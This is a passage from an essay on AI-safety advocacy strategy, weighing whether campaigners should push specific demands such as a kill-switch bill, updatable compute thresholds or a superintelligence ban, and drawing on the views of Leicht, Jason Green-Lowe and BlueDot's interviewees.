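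The polls also don't measure how much people care. BlueDot notes that most Britons worry about AI and favour regulating it, but far fewer treat it as a priority. In the study of SOPA and PIPA, legislators listened to donors until an issue became prominent, and then to voters. Senators therefore have little reason to act quickly on kill switches if the 86% who support them would not change their votes over the issue.

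### How specific should a demand be?

In September 2025, Leicht argued against popular campaigns with specific demands, because the technology keeps changing and nobody yet knows which policies will prove useful. A movement that had organised around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, would by then have been asking for something unworkable. Popular movements can't change their demands as quickly as small expert groups can, since members who joined for one demand may see a new one as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see a drop in the risk of extinction.

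He also thought vague demands would fail because legislators could satisfy a general call for AI regulation with laws that did nothing for safety. He considered mild measures such as transparency rules too dull to rally people, and he feared that other causes, such as jobs or the environment, would take over any movement that grew large. He preferred narrow organisations with a clear constituency, such as Encode, which had sponsored both Californian bills.

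Leicht's argument about thresholds applies less to legislation than to slogans, because a bill can allow its thresholds to be updated. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its computing threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of the new board. This procedural provision within a substantive demand would have removed the need to campaign for each new number. The Kill Switch Act uses cost and revenue instead of operations. Those figures also become outdated, because a model that costs $150 million to train falls out of coverage if the price of computing halves, but a department with power to update them could fix that.

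His prediction about movements has a mixed record. The Future of Life Institute stopped calling for its GPT-4 pause and called for a ban on superintelligence instead, without any obvious split among its supporters, perhaps because few of them had done more than sign their names. The ban is also the kind of single, simple goal that he said AI safety lacked. On the other hand, Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation, is now petitioning for the Sanders and Casar bill, and Sanders also sponsored the data centre moratorium. The new allies bring more supporters, but some of them might settle for fewer data centres.

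Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that campaigners already knew enough to ask for specific rules. He said the sensible policies all required a company to check with someone else before releasing a billion-dollar model, whether an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a protected whistleblower, and that any of them would be better than no rule. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. He advised campaigners to endorse bills with sponsors from both parties, and he criticised the reliance on President Biden's executive order, which had no Republican support to protect it. His group had drafted a model bill for a federal licensing agency in 2024, partly so that Congress would have a text ready when a crisis came.

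The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in the next summer. Its closure is better evidence about funders than about Green-Lowe's argument, since donors had plenty of other groups to choose from. The aftermath of the break-in supports about half of that argument. The break-in created an opportunity for legislation, and a bipartisan bill was ready within two days, but Congress went home for the elections without passing it.

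BlueDot's interviewees were worried about campaigners contradicting each other. One said that incompatible requests made the British government think civil society could not agree on what it wanted, which made it easier for the government to do nothing. Some advised against mobilising people for narrow policies without thinking through the consequences. Most agreed that public support for treating AI risk as a priority would help even without a specific request.

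American groups agreed far more on the kill switch than on the superintelligence ban, but neither bill has been voted on yet, so agreement among campaigners has not been enough by itself to secure a vote.
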